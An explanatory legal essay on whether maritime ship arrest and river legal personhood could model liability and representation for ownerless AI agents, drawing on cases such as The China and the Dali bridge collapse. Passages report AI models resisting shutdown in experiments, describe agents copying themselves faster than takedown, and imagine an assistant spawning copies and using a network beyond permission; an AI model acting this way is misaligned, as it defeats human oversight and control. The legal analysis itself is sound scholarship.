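# Ship arrest and river guardianship as models for AI liability and representation

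## What it means to sue a thing or to give it a guardian

In ship arrest, a procedure in maritime law, a court seizes a vessel and, if nobody pays or offers a guarantee, sells it to pay the people who have claims against it. River guardianship is much newer. A legislature or court declares a river a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights or duties in law, and names people to act for it, as New Zealand's Parliament did for the Whanganui River in 2017. Scholars have proposed ship arrest for AI systems so that victims can collect money, and guardianship so that someone can speak for any interests the systems may have.

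### An agent that outlives its owner

One imagined case motivates much of this writing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that raises its own money and pays its own server bills, and so keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it harms someone, and the victim can find no person to hold responsible.

The system in this story is an AI agent, a running system that takes actions over time and consists of a model plus its memory, tools, accounts and credentials. It is also ownerless, meaning that nobody can identify or reach an owner or operator. An owner's death is only one possible cause. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the legal scholar Fagan (2026) adds lost ownership records, agents that other agents create without human instruction, and owners who hide their connection, for instance to avoid tax. In *Agent Inheritance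 Protocol*, a work of speculative design, Hu and Fangting (2026) add lost cryptographic keys and online collectives whose members drift away. On their account, an agent funded by a blockchain wallet freezes when the money runs out, and anyone can restart it decades later by topping up the wallet.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four levels. At Level 1 a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power. At Level 2 the agent funds itself, with expected revenue at least equal to its spending on model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A Level 3 agent copies itself onto new servers faster than anyone can take the copies down, and a Level 4 agent also revises its own strategies and code. As of April 2026, Qu, Zhao and colleagues knew of no complete example of a self-sovereign agent. The partial examples included Truth Terminal,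 a chatbot with its own social-media account and crypto wallet, and Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents issue tokens to cover their costs and breed successors. Most such agents had a single source of income, usually the sale of novelty coins.

Qu and colleagues doubted that agents could fund themselves, partly because leading agents had succeeded only 2.5% of the time in 2025 results from the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. An agent that completes a job may also fail to make a profit if it spends heavily on model calls and tools. But they expected the obstacle to shrink as models improved and running costs fell. On their account, an agent needs only a narrow line of paying work, or spells of profitable operation, to keep going.

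The opening case needs only a Level 2 agent, and at Level 2 people can still contact the company that runs the server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that a wallet does not prove an agent is autonomous, because a system administrator can still switch off the machine even if the wallet lets the agent pay without human approval. Hu and Fangting describe harder cases, in which sealed hardware prevents even the person who deployed the agent from extracting its keys. Even if switching off the machine works, it would stop the harm but would not compensate anyone for it.

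Compensating victims and representing any interests the agent itself may have require quite different legal arrangements. Leibo and colleagues use the ship as their model for what an AI system might owe to others and the river as their model for what people might owe to it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) similarly divides the reasons for making anything a legal person into instrumental and inherent ones. Instrumental reasons concern convenience, such as being able to sue one company instead of a thousand shareholders. Inherent reasons rest on the belief that the entity matters in its own right. Chesterman finds neither kind sufficient for AI at present. Any liability scheme also has to meet Chesterman's objection that a judgment against an AI "person" is an empty formality if that person owns nothing.

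The two jobs can also conflict, because an agent's representative may oppose selling or deleting the agent to compensate a victim.

### Claims against persons and claims against things

An action in personam is a claim against a person or a company. If the claimant wins, the defendant must pay and can use any of its assets to do so. Most AI litigation so far takes this form. After a teenager's suicide, a lawsuit in Florida named the developers of an AI chatbot as defendants, but not the chatbot itself, and in 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss it, as Qu and colleagues note. California has since passed a law that stops developers from arguing in civil cases that the AI system itself is responsible for the harm, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

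A claim of this kind needs a defendant whom the claimant can find and who can pay. But the people behind AI agents may be dead, outside the court's jurisdiction, hard to locate, or too poor to satisfy a judgment (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, *How to Count AIs*, 2026).

An action in rem is a claim against a thing. Suppose a foreign freighter wrecks a pier, and the freighter's owner is a shell company that doesn't reply to letters. The pier's owner files a claim against the ship, and a court officer arrests it, which means seizing it so that it can be used to satisfy the claim. If nobody comes forward to defend the ship, the court sells it and pays the pier's owner out of the proceeds. The judgment binds everyone with an interest in the ship, including people who never came to court. But a claimant with only a claim in rem can collect no more than the ship is worth, and the court can act only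 if the ship is within its power.

Claimants can bring both kinds of claim in one case, and the thing need not be a ship. Norton Rose Fulbright's *In rem and quasi in rem jurisdiction in digital assets disputes* (2025) discusses *Timoria LLC v. Anis*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery issued an opinion in October 2025. The case title lists a human defendant and, as a defendant in rem, "1064.994 ETH", an amount of the cryptocurrency ether. An AI agent's wallet would hold similar assets.

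*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) argues that naming a thing as defendant does not make it a party with rights of its own. Its examples are *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, from 1828, and a 1941 case against eleven and a quarter dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". Neither case gave the wine or the powders standing, which is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Suing the goods let the court decide who should have them when the people with an interest in them were unknown or absent. Alexander and colleagues accept that the practice may descend from the deodand, a medieval doctrine that treated a harmful object or animal as something like a culprit, but they see no trace of that idea in the modern procedure.

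Leibo and colleagues describe the same maritime procedure as personifying the vessel, so that there is always a defendant to sanction. The owner of the wrecked pier is paid from the sale under either description, but the difference matters to anyone who cites ship arrest as a precedent for making AI systems legal persons, because the procedural reading seriously weakens that argument. If a court can condemn casks of wine without treating them as persons, a legislature could let courts seize an AI agent's wallet without treating the agent as a person.

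### Who counts as a person, and who may speak for one

Lawyers commonly divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. Alexander and colleagues distinguish the two by where their status comes from. A legislature or registrar creates a company, decides which rights it gets, and can take those rights away or dissolve it. A human being exists before any legal act, so registering a birth recognises somebody who is already there. Natural persons have rights, such as life and freedom from slavery, that no change of policy can lawfully cancel.

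A proposal to "give AI systems rights" could mean drafting something like articles of incorporation, with whatever powers the drafters find useful. It could also mean finding that a particular system already has a nature that the law ought to respect, whether or not that is convenient. Alexander and colleagues hold that the first can never grow into the second, just as a family firm cannot become the person who runs it. They would leave today's systems as objects, and they argue tentatively for recognising some far more humanlike future ones. Leibo and colleagues reject this distinction. In their view, communities confer every form of personhood, including that of humans, and the search for an underlying nature is a distraction.

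Alexander and colleagues deny that rivers bridge the two groups, though they appear to. They argue that a legislature can create a legal person by statute and abolish it by repeal, but cannot create or abolish a river that way. The legal person and the water must therefore be different things, and the statute has really created an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. The logic is hard to fault, though it fits awkwardly with the New Zealand law, which describes the river as a living, indivisible whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people. On this account, a legal person set up "for" an AI agent on the river model would consist of human office-holders, and the agent, still an object in law, would have no right to direct them.

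Those office-holders could be guardians or next friends. A guardian has continuing authority to act for a legal person that cannot act for itself, and owes it a duty to serve its interests. A next friend has a narrower role, in which a court lets them sue for a party that cannot sue for itself but does not make them its permanent guardian. When a car injures a six-year-old, for example, a parent can bring the child's claim as next friend, but the claim and any damages belong to the child.

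Standing is a separate requirement. A fisherman downstream of a chemical plant can sue over the lost catch because the loss is his own, but nobody can claim the damage to the river itself as a personal loss. A guardian is useful largely because, once the river is a legal person, the guardian can bring the river's claim without proving a private injury. A next friend cannot help if the thing has no claim to bring. The law can also protect something without giving it standing. Alexander and colleagues point out that animal welfare laws restrict how people treat animals, although the law everywhere classes animals as objects. A legislature could in principle protect an AI system in the same way without appointing anyone to represent it.

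### Which part of an AI system is the "thing"

A court officer who boards a freighter knows what to arrest, but an AI "system" can mean several things, and seizure would affect each of them very differently.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as a computer program, often created by learning from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. The learning produces weights, the long list of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy it, and anyone on the internet can download the file for an open-weight model, so seizing one copy doesn't deprive anyone of the model. An instance is a copy of the model running on a set of chips. It may last a few seconds, and Arbel and colleagues note that even one conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. A court could order a company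 to stop an instance, but the court would then have nothing to sell.

The remaining option is the agent, a word with no settled definition in the field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, expressly declines to choose one. It does identify the difference that matters for liability, which is that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website. An agent may also have a wallet, customers and login credentials, and these are the parts of it that are worth money. Leibo and colleagues therefore aim their proposals at long-running agents rather than the underlying models.

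Even an AI agent has unclear boundaries. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant in 2030 whose owner agrees to let it speed up the internet connection. It launches seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out a group of small models that are cheap to run. Three months later, two FBI agents visit because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody will take responsibility for the instance that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which finds the human behind an action, from "thick" identification, which finds the group of AI processes that share a set of goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever would change its behaviour in response. A claim in rem for compensation instead needs proof that links the harm to an asset within a court's reach.

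Representation raises the same puzzle, since a guardian must know what to protect. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues reply that this achieves little if the thing with the goals is an instance or a swarm. The philosopher Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. Experiments by Palisade Research, a safety group, suggest that the choice of unit can affect behaviour. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This is thin evidence about interests, but it suggests that a guardian of the weights and a guardian of one long-running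 agent might want different things from a court.

Ships, rivers and AI agents differ on almost every point that would matter to a judge or guardian, and five questions show the differences.

1. Can anyone find the thing and hold it? A ship has to dock somewhere. A file can be in many places at once.
2. What is it worth? The answer caps what a victim can collect from the thing alone, and for an agent it may come down to the balance of a wallet.
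3. Who is hurt when a court takes it? Seizure can land on crews, customers and others who did nothing wrong, and perhaps on the thing itself if it has interests.
4. Who speaks for it? The candidates include an owner defending property, a guardian, a next friend, or nobody at all.
5. Who appoints and pays that speaker? A guardian whose budget depends on the company or ministry causing the damage has a reason to keep quiet.

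## How a ship is arrested, released or sold

Suppose a freighter runs into a tanker anchored off Virginia and does $5 million of damage. At the moment of impact, the tanker's owner acquires a maritime lien on the freighter. Such liens arise chiefly from collisions, salvage, unpaid crew wages and, in the United States, unpaid bills for fuel and repairs. The holder doesn't have to possess the ship or register the lien. The lien survives a sale, so a company that buys the freighter a month later takes it with the $5 million claim attached, even if nobody mentioned the collision. A holder who waits too long to enforce the lien can lose it.

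### From complaint to custody

American federal courts arrest ships under the US Code's *Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions*. Rule C covers how to start an action in rem, and Rule E governs seizure, release and sale. The tanker's owner first files a complaint and swears that it is true. The complaint must describe the freighter with reasonable particularity and state that the ship is in the court's district or will be there while the case is pending. Rule C does not require the claimant to identify the ship's owner.

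A judge then reads the papers and, if the conditions for an action in rem appear to exist, orders the clerk to issue a warrant. In an emergency the clerk can issue one without a judge's order, though the claimant may later have to prove the emergency. Under the Southern District of Florida's local *Rule C. Action in Rem*, nobody has to tell the owner about the judge's review. Even a day's warning could give the owner time to order the ship to sea.

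A US marshal, an officer who carries out the orders of federal courts, takes the ship into custody. If taking possession is impracticable, the marshal fixes the warrant to the ship where it is easy to see and leaves copies with whoever is in charge. The marshal can also ask customs officers to refuse the ship clearance to leave port. All this has to happen inside the court's district, so a ship that has already left can be arrested only if it returns or another court orders the arrest. The crew can often keep loading and unloading cargo after an arrest. The Eastern District of Michigan's *Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* allows this unless the ship's safekeeping requires otherwise.

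The claimant has to publicise the case because the judgment will also bind absent parties. If nobody has obtained the ship's release within 14 days, the claimant must give notice in a newspaper, according to the rules reproduced in the UK P&I Club's *Arrest of ships in USA*. The US Code's *Preferred mortgage liens and enforcement* also requires actual notice to the ship's master, mortgage lenders and anyone who has recorded a lien. Other creditors then have a reason to come forward, and in southern Florida the local *Rule E. Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* requires them to present their claims once the ship is in custody.

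An owner who wants to contest the claim files a sworn statement of interest in the ship, normally within 14 days, and an answer to the complaint within 21 days after that. Before a 2009 amendment, the periods were 10 and 20 days. The owner can also demand a prompt hearing, at which the claimant must show why the arrest should stand. Rule E lets the owner limit this appearance to the claim that led to the arrest. Without that limit, appearing in court to defend the ship could expose the owner to unrelated lawsuits.

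### Berth, crew and upkeep

An arrested freighter still needs a berth, insurance, fuel for its generators and enough crew to keep it safe. The claimant usually pays these costs first. Rule E preserves a federal statute that requires deposits for the expense of seizing and keeping property, and under the Eastern District of Michigan rule, the person who asks for a custodian pays the fees as they arise. These costs can make arrest a poor choice for someone with a small claim against a large ship.

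The claimant has a good chance of getting the money back. Someone must pay the court officers' accrued charges before the marshal releases a ship, and the Eastern District of Missouri's *Actions in Rem and Quasi in Rem* requires the owner to pay them. If the court sells the ship instead, it repays approved expenses from the sale price before it pays anyone else.

After a ship is arrested, its owner still owes the crew their wages, and the crew do not become employees of the court. They also have a maritime lien for wages earned before the arrest. If the owner stops paying, sailors who stay aboard to keep the ship safe may have to ask the court to treat their pay as a cost of custody.

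To stop these bills from mounting, the court can sell the ship before trial if the ship is deteriorating, if custody costs too much, or if there is an unreasonable delay in securing its release. The court then holds the money while the parties argue about who should have it.

### Release against security

Most owners get the ship released before then by providing security, which may be a bond, a deposit or a written guarantee. If the parties can't agree on its form and amount, the court sets a sum that covers the claim "fairly stated" with interest and costs. Rule E caps that sum at twice the claim or the ship's appraised value, whichever is smaller. For a $5 million claim against a freighter worth $8 million, the cap is $8 million, though the court would normally set a figure nearer to $5 million. If the freighter were worth only $3 million, its owner could free it with $3 million in security.

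After release, the ship can sail and the case continues against the security. The US Supreme Court's *The Palmyra* (1827) described security as "a mere substitute for the thing itself". Under the Eastern District of Virginia's *Actions In Rem*, the claimant can skip the arrest if all parties accept a written undertaking to pay any judgment against the ship. The undertaking then "shall become the party in place of the vessel". Shipowners' liability insurers, known as P&I (protection and indemnity) clubs, often supply these undertakings. An owner who expects several claims can also file a general bond in advance, and the ship stays free as long as the bond is at least double the claimants' total demands.

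Arrest puts strong pressure on owners because a ship may be worth tens of millions of dollars, and in custody it earns little or nothing while its bills keep coming. The owner can't copy the ship and trade with the copy. A public register ties the ship to a flag and a named owner, and the ship has to call at ports, where officials can hold it. Even an owner who thinks a claim is weak will usually find it cheaper to post security and argue later. But if the ship is worth less than the claims and bills against it, the owner may do better by walking away.

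### Attachment under Rule B

Attachment under Rule B can also keep a ship at a dock under guard, but it starts from a different claim. Suppose the freighter stays out of American ports, but the company that owned it at the time of the collision has a second ship in Norfolk. The tanker's owner has no lien on the second ship, because that ship did no damage, but can sue the company in personam, swear that the company cannot be found in the district, and ask the court to attach the ship. The court could also attach a bank balance or a debt that a customer owes the company. It can attach property only up to the amount of the claim.

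According to a committee note reproduced in Justia's *Rule C*, a foreign company cannot avoid attachment by appointing a local agent to receive court papers after the claimant has filed the complaint and affidavit. The company could then claim to be present in the district, but attachment is meant to provide security as well as to bring the defendant to court.

Attachment works only if the company is liable and owns the property. If the company sold the second ship last week, the claimant has nothing to attach in Norfolk, whereas the lien on the freighter would have survived a similar sale. A claimant with no person or company to sue also cannot use Rule B.

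### Default, sale and the order of payment

If nobody appears for the freighter, the claimant asks for judgment by default and an order of sale. The marshal sells the ship, usually at auction, and pays the money into court. Under *Court sales to enforce preferred mortgage liens and maritime liens* (46 U.S.C. § 31326), the sale ends every claim that existed against the ship on the day of sale. Those claims then attach to the sale money, in the same amounts and with the same priorities. Because the buyer gets a ship free of old debts, bidders can offer more, which also helps the creditors.

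Say the freighter sells for $8 million. Custody has cost $0.4 million, the crew are owed $0.6 million, the collision claim is $5 million, and a bank holds a mortgage for $6 million. The claims come to $12 million.

| Order of payment | Claim | Paid | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody costs approved by the court | $0.4 million | $0.4 million | $7.6 million |
| Crew wages | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $7.0 million |
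| Collision damage | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Bank's mortgage | $6.0 million | $2.0 million | $0 |

The bank recovers $2 million and is $4 million short. It can pursue the borrower for the rest, if the borrower has any assets left. Section 31326 of title 46 of the US Code produces this order by placing a "preferred" mortgage, one that meets certain formalities, above all claims except court-approved expenses, court costs and "preferred maritime liens". Another section of the title defines those liens to include claims for crew wages and for damage from a maritime tort, such as a negligent collision. Section 31326 doesn't rank wages against collision damage. Judges have decided that order case by case and generally put wages first, but here there is enough money to pay both in full.

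The result can depend on the ship's flag. Suppose a Virginia company is also owed $0.5 million for fuel supplied after the bank recorded its mortgage. On an American ship, the supplier ranks behind the bank and gets nothing. On a foreign ship whose mortgage has no US government guarantee, section 31326 puts the supplier ahead, so the supplier recovers $0.5 million and the bank only $1.5 million. A lender can thus lose money to creditors it has never heard of, because of events it did not cause. Banks that finance ships know this in advance and can insist on insurance.

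Clean title is worth much less if it isn't recognised abroad. An old creditor might arrest the ship again at its next port, or the previous registry might refuse to delete its registration. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the International Effects of Judicial Sales of Ships, usually called the Beijing Convention because states began signing it in Beijing in September 2023. Once a court in a member state has given the required notice and sold a ship with clean title, the buyer receives a certificate. Other member states must then recognise the title, their registrars must delete or transfer the registration, and their courts must refuse to arrest the ship for older claims, unless this would plainly violate public policy. The treaty came into force in February 2026, after the required three ratifications, and binds only the states that have joined.

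### *The China*: a ship liable for a pilot nobody chose

On 15 July 1863 the British steamship *China* left New York for Liverpool. Just outside Sandy Hook, at the entrance to the harbour, it hit and sank the *Kentucky*, an American brig arriving from Cardenas. A licensed harbour pilot was directing the *China*. The crew had obeyed his orders, and everyone agreed that the collision was entirely his fault.

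The *China*'s owners had not chosen the pilot. A New York statute of 1857 required the master of every foreign ship to take a licensed pilot, and it gave the first pilot to offer his services a right to the job. A master who refused still had to pay the pilot's fee. When the *Kentucky*'s owners brought an action in rem, a suit against the ship itself, the *China*'s owners argued that it would be deeply unjust to make people pay for an act that the law had forced on them.

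In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court accepted that the pilotage was compulsory but still held the ship liable. Good English authority supported the owners, because in England a ship was liable only if its owners were, and a compulsory pilot's fault excused both. Justice Swayne reviewed the English cases at length and found judges who disliked the rule. One, Sir Robert Phillimore, had called the exemption "fruitful of injustice".

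Swayne argued on practical grounds that a pilot could rarely pay for a sunken ship, so if victims could sue only him, those with the largest losses would have the least chance of recovering them. On legal grounds, he argued that the collision itself put a lien on the ship, which stayed with it "into whosesoever hands it may come". This liability did not come from the ordinary law of employers and employees. He added that the owners had sent the ship to New York voluntarily and should have known the law there.

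Swayne also pointed out that the pilot worked for the ship's benefit, that the owner paid him, and that the master could take over from a pilot who was drunk or plainly incompetent. These points are in tension with the rest of the opinion, because if the pilot in substance worked for the owner, the owner would be liable in the ordinary way and the court would not need a special rule about ships. Justice Clifford, joined by Justice Field, agreed with the result but denied that a law requiring a fee amounted to compulsion. They thought liability depended on the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer.

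In a second accident in the same port, on 10 December 1892, the French liner *La Bretagne* struck a pier as it left New York for Le Havre, doing more than $13,000 of damage. A compulsory pilot was again solely to blame, but this time the pier's owner sued the shipping company rather than the ship. The company won in the US Supreme Court's *Homer Ramsdell Transportation Company v. La Compagnie Générale Transatlantique* (1901). Justice Gray explained that the common law makes employers answer for their employees because employers choose them and give them orders, and the shipping company had neither chosen the pilot nor given him orders.

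The pier's owner could not have arrested *La Bretagne* instead, because admiralty courts did not then hear claims for damage on land. Congress changed that in 1948, so a pier owner can now use the procedure that the *Kentucky*'s owners used. Under the two decisions, a compulsory pilot's negligence makes the ship liable but not the owner personally. The owner can lose the ship, but the victim can't collect from the owner's house, bank account or other ships. Separate rules may limit an owner's liability even when the owner's own employees are at fault.

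### The ship or its owner as defendant

*The China* is the case that best supports personification, the theory that the ship itself is the wrongdoer. If the ship's owner had done nothing wrong and owed nothing, the question is who did owe the money. Justice Story had given the theory its classic wording decades earlier.

*The Palmyra* concerned an armed brig, sailing under a Spanish commission, that an American warship captured in 1822 on suspicion of piracy. The brig's defenders argued that the government could not take it unless a court had first convicted somebody of a crime. Story held that no conviction was necessary. In such cases, he wrote, the thing is "primarily considered as the offender", which he then softened to "or rather the offence is attached primarily to the thing". The justices divided over whether the evidence was good enough to condemn the brig, so it went back to its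 claimants.

In the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), the owners lost their ship because of their captain's conduct, although the government admitted that they had neither planned nor authorised it. They had sent the brig from New York to the Mexican port of Guaymas on ordinary business in 1840. During the voyage, the captain, Joseph Nunez, chased other ships and fired at them, and he charged a Portuguese captain twenty dollars for the shot he had fired at him. The owners kept the cargo because the piracy statute covered only the vessel and Justice Story would not extend a penal law to the cargo.

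Story wrote that the law treated the vessel as the offender "without any regard whatsoever" to the owner's conduct. But he justified this by "the necessity of the case", since taking the ship might be the only adequate way to stop the wrong or compensate the victim. He also quoted Chief Justice Marshall's remark that inanimate matter can commit no offence, and that a ship acts through its crew. Neither judge seems to have believed that a ship could itself be guilty. Both early cases also involved forfeiture, in which the owner permanently loses the ship to the state. This is harsher than holding a ship liable for collision damage.

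In *The Western Maid* (*Ex parte United States*, 1922), the Supreme Court considered whether a collision involving a ship in government service could create a claim enforceable once the ship passed into private hands. Government immunity blocked any claim while the ship was in public service, so the claimants had to argue that the ship itself had committed a wrong. Justice Holmes replied that the ship's personality "is a fiction not a fact", and that it would be strange for the law to invent a fiction and then let it create a liability the law had otherwise refused. But he accepted that the fiction still applied to private wrongs, so *The China* remained good law.

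The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, went further in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* (decided in October 1997 and reported in 1998). According to *Republic of India v India Steamship Co Ltd* (1997) in Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter, the *Indian Grace* was carrying munitions from Sweden to India when fire broke out in a hold. The cargo's owners first sued in personam in India over the part of the cargo that never arrived, then in rem in England for damage to the whole cargo. A 1982 English statute bars a claimant who has won a judgment abroad from suing again on the same cause of action between the same parties. The cargo's owners therefore had a strong reason to argue that the parties were different, because they had sued a company in India and a ship in England.

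The Lords held that the shipowner was the real defendant both times, and the second claim failed. Casemine, a case-law database, traces this view to *The Dictator*, an English decision of 1892 under which, once owners come to court to defend their ship, the action proceeds against them personally as well. On this theory, arrest is a way to force the owner to appear and provide security. English law can also let a claimant proceed against another ship in the same ownership, as the cargo's owners did here by serving their claim on the *Indian Endurance*. Allowing this makes very little sense unless the claim is really against the owner.

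The owner theory does not easily explain the maritime lien. A company that innocently buys the freighter from the opening example owes the tanker's owner nothing, yet it can lose the ship. Calling the company "the real defendant" correctly identifies who will contest the claim in court, but doesn't explain why the ship should be sold to pay a previous owner's debt.

A simpler explanation is that the lien is a property right. Someone who buys a house with an unpaid mortgage can lose it without having borrowed anything, and nobody treats the house as the borrower. *The China* compares the maritime lien to hypothecation, a kind of security over property that stays in the debtor's hands. This reading explains why the claim follows the ship and is limited to the ship's value. It also fits the Virginia rule that an insurer's written promise can replace a ship as the defendant, since the promise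 did not cause the damage. And it supports Alexander and colleagues, who treat suits against casks of wine as a procedural convenience. It explains less well why the lien should arise when the owner was blameless, and for that the courts have mostly relied on Swayne's practical point about who can pay.

These theories matter most when the owner has vanished. If the ship is the wrongdoer, the court still has a defendant, and it can sell the ship and pay the victim as usual. If the owner is the real defendant, arresting the ship pressures nobody. The court in *The Indian Grace* didn't decide what should happen then, because the ship's owner was present, but a court that took its reasoning literally would need some other ground for the sale. The property reading supplies one, since a security interest survives the debtor's disappearance. American procedure works this way in practice. A claimant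 can satisfy Rule C by identifying the ship and a lien on it, and if nobody answers the notices, the court can sell the ship.

The lack of an owner would therefore not by itself prevent this procedure from being used against an AI agent with a wallet. The harder requirements are a lien and proof of fault. Liens on ships come from centuries of maritime law, and a legislature would have to create an equivalent for software. In *The China*, the court decided whether the ship was "in fault" by looking at what the pilot had done. If no human was directing an agent when it caused harm, a court would need a standard for judging the agent's own conduct, or a rule that made its assets answer for the harm regardless of fault.

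## When the ship does not cover the loss: the Dali and abandoned crews

A ship can do far more damage than it is worth. Early on 26 March 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a support of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers who were filling potholes on it, and the wreckage closed the port. Federal investigators traced the blackout to a single loose signal wire, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026).

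### The 1851 cap

Six days later, the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, both based in Singapore, asked a federal court to cap their liability. They relied on the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, which Congress passed to encourage investment in American shipping. The Act lets an owner limit liability for an accident to the ship's value afterwards plus "pending freight", the money earned by carrying cargo on that voyage. The cap applies only if the fault lay outside the owner's "privity or knowledge", which for a company roughly means what its responsible managers knew or should have discovered. A helmsman's mistake normally leaves the cap in place, but an owner can lose it if a manager on shore lets a ship sail with a known defect.

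The companies put the *Dali*'s value before the accident at up to $90 million. They subtracted at least $28 million for repairs and $19.5 million for salvage, then added $1.17 million of freight, which gave a cap of about $43.7 million.

The ship is valued after the accident, so the worst wrecks leave the smallest funds for claimants. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* broke up off Cornwall in 1967, its owner asked a New York court for a cap of $50, the value of the one surviving lifeboat. The owner's insurance doesn't count towards the fund.

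Congress has loosened the liability cap for deaths and injuries. If the fund is too small, the owner of a seagoing ship may have to raise the part reserved for these claims to $420 per gross ton, or roughly $40 million for the *Dali*, which is about 95,000 gross tons. For these claims, the Act also treats what the captain or the owner's superintendent knew at the start of the voyage as the owner's own knowledge, which makes the cap easier to defeat.

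An owner who seeks the cap can bring every claimant into one court. According to Chesapeake Bay Magazine, more than 60 people had brought cases against the *Dali*'s owners, and the judge had the claimants divide into four groups, each of which needed a separate decision on the cap.

### The fund and the settlements

The first official estimate for a new bridge was $1.7 billion to $1.9 billion. In November 2025, the Maryland Transportation Authority (2025) raised it to between $4.3 billion and $5.2 billion. Thorpe (2026) reported in *Maryland DTA Defends $5.2B Estimate to Rebuild Baltimore's Key Bridge* that state officials were still defending the $5.2 billion figure in mid-2026, after rejecting a contractor's bid as far too high. The federal government separately claimed $103,078,056 for its response to the collapse.

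Claimants normally share a limitation fund in proportion to their losses. The table treats Maryland and the federal government as the only claimants and uses the top estimate for the bridge as Maryland's loss.

| Claimant | Loss | Share of a $43.7 million fund | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | $5.2 billion | $42.85 million | $2.25 billion |
| Federal government | $103.1 million | $0.85 million | $101.98 million |
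| Bereaved families and injured workers | Not public | Up to about $40 million, reserved for them | Not public |

Maryland would have recovered less than one cent on the dollar. The actual division would have been more complicated because Maryland also claimed for lost tolls and environmental harm, cargo owners and others wanted a share, and some federal claims, such as the cost of clearing a wreck, may fall outside the cap. But the two published settlements total about 54 times the fund, so claims against the companies added roughly $2.3 billion to what the ship alone could have covered.

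The Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit* shows that the federal settlement, announced in October 2024, covered nearly all of the government's claim. Maryland's deal, announced in April 2026 and completed on 12 May, covers only 43% to 52% of the bridge's estimated cost. Federal taxpayers pay most of the rest, because Congress agreed to fund all of the emergency reconstruction, less whatever Maryland recovers.

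Insurance probably influenced these sums more than the ship's value did. The Maryland Attorney General's Office said it had examined the companies' resources, "including available insurance limits", before it settled. The *Dali*'s liability insurer, the Britannia P&I Club, belongs to a group of shipowners' mutual insurers that share large claims and together buy reinsurance up to about $3.1 billion.

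The companies may also get some of their money back. Maryland plans to sue the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, which investigators also found at fault. According to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026), the state keeps the first $50 million it recovers from Hyundai and half of the rest, and Grace Ocean and Synergy get the other half. If Hyundai paid $450 million, Maryland would keep $250 million and the two companies would receive $200 million between them.

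### A cap that no judge ruled on

The trial over the cap was due to open on 1 June 2026. On 12 May, prosecutors announced an indictment of two Synergy companies and a shore-based superintendent. They allege that the operator knowingly relied on an improper fuel pump and then lied to investigators, according to AP (2026). Synergy denies the allegations, and prosecutors have not charged Grace Ocean. The charges matter to the cap because they concern what managers knew. Lawyers for the city and county of Baltimore argued that a conviction would "conclusively demonstrate" that the companies could not use the Act, according to The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026).

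By 29 May the companies had reached more than 30 settlements, according to Riviera, a shipping publication. These resolved all the claims over the six deaths. Judge James Bredar then postponed the trial indefinitely, saying he was "highly frustrated" on the public's behalf. No court has decided whether the cap applies, so the settlements reflect how risky each side thought a trial would be. The companies did not admit wrongdoing in any of them (Simpson, 2026, *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*).

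The criminal case continues. *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in June the ship's chief engineer admitted to criminal conduct in an agreement that defers his prosecution. The companies' trial is set for October 2027, according to WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse*. If convicted, Synergy could be fined up to twice the loss it caused. The Justice Department puts that loss at $5 billion or more, so the theoretical maximum fine is at least $10 billion, regardless of what the *Dali* is worth.

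Some people who lost money will get nothing, no matter how much money the companies have. On 25 August, Bredar relied on *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*, a 1927 Supreme Court decision, to dismiss most of the remaining economic claims. In that case, a dry dock negligently damaged a ship's propeller, and the Court refused to compensate someone who had lost the use of the ship but did not own it. The rule bars most claims for financial loss caused by damage to somebody else's property.

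In August, a judge dismissed claims by dockworkers who had missed shifts, a sugar refiner, and a shipping line whose vessels could not reach their berth, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*. The parties had already settled or dropped all but ten of the 54 original claims. The city can still seek payment for a damaged water main, the county can do so for its shoreline if it proves that it owns what was damaged, and four cargo claims survive. The ruling matters for AI because an agent that disabled a widely used online service would mostly cause financial loss without physical damage, and a defendant's ability to pay would not help victims whose claims the law excludes.

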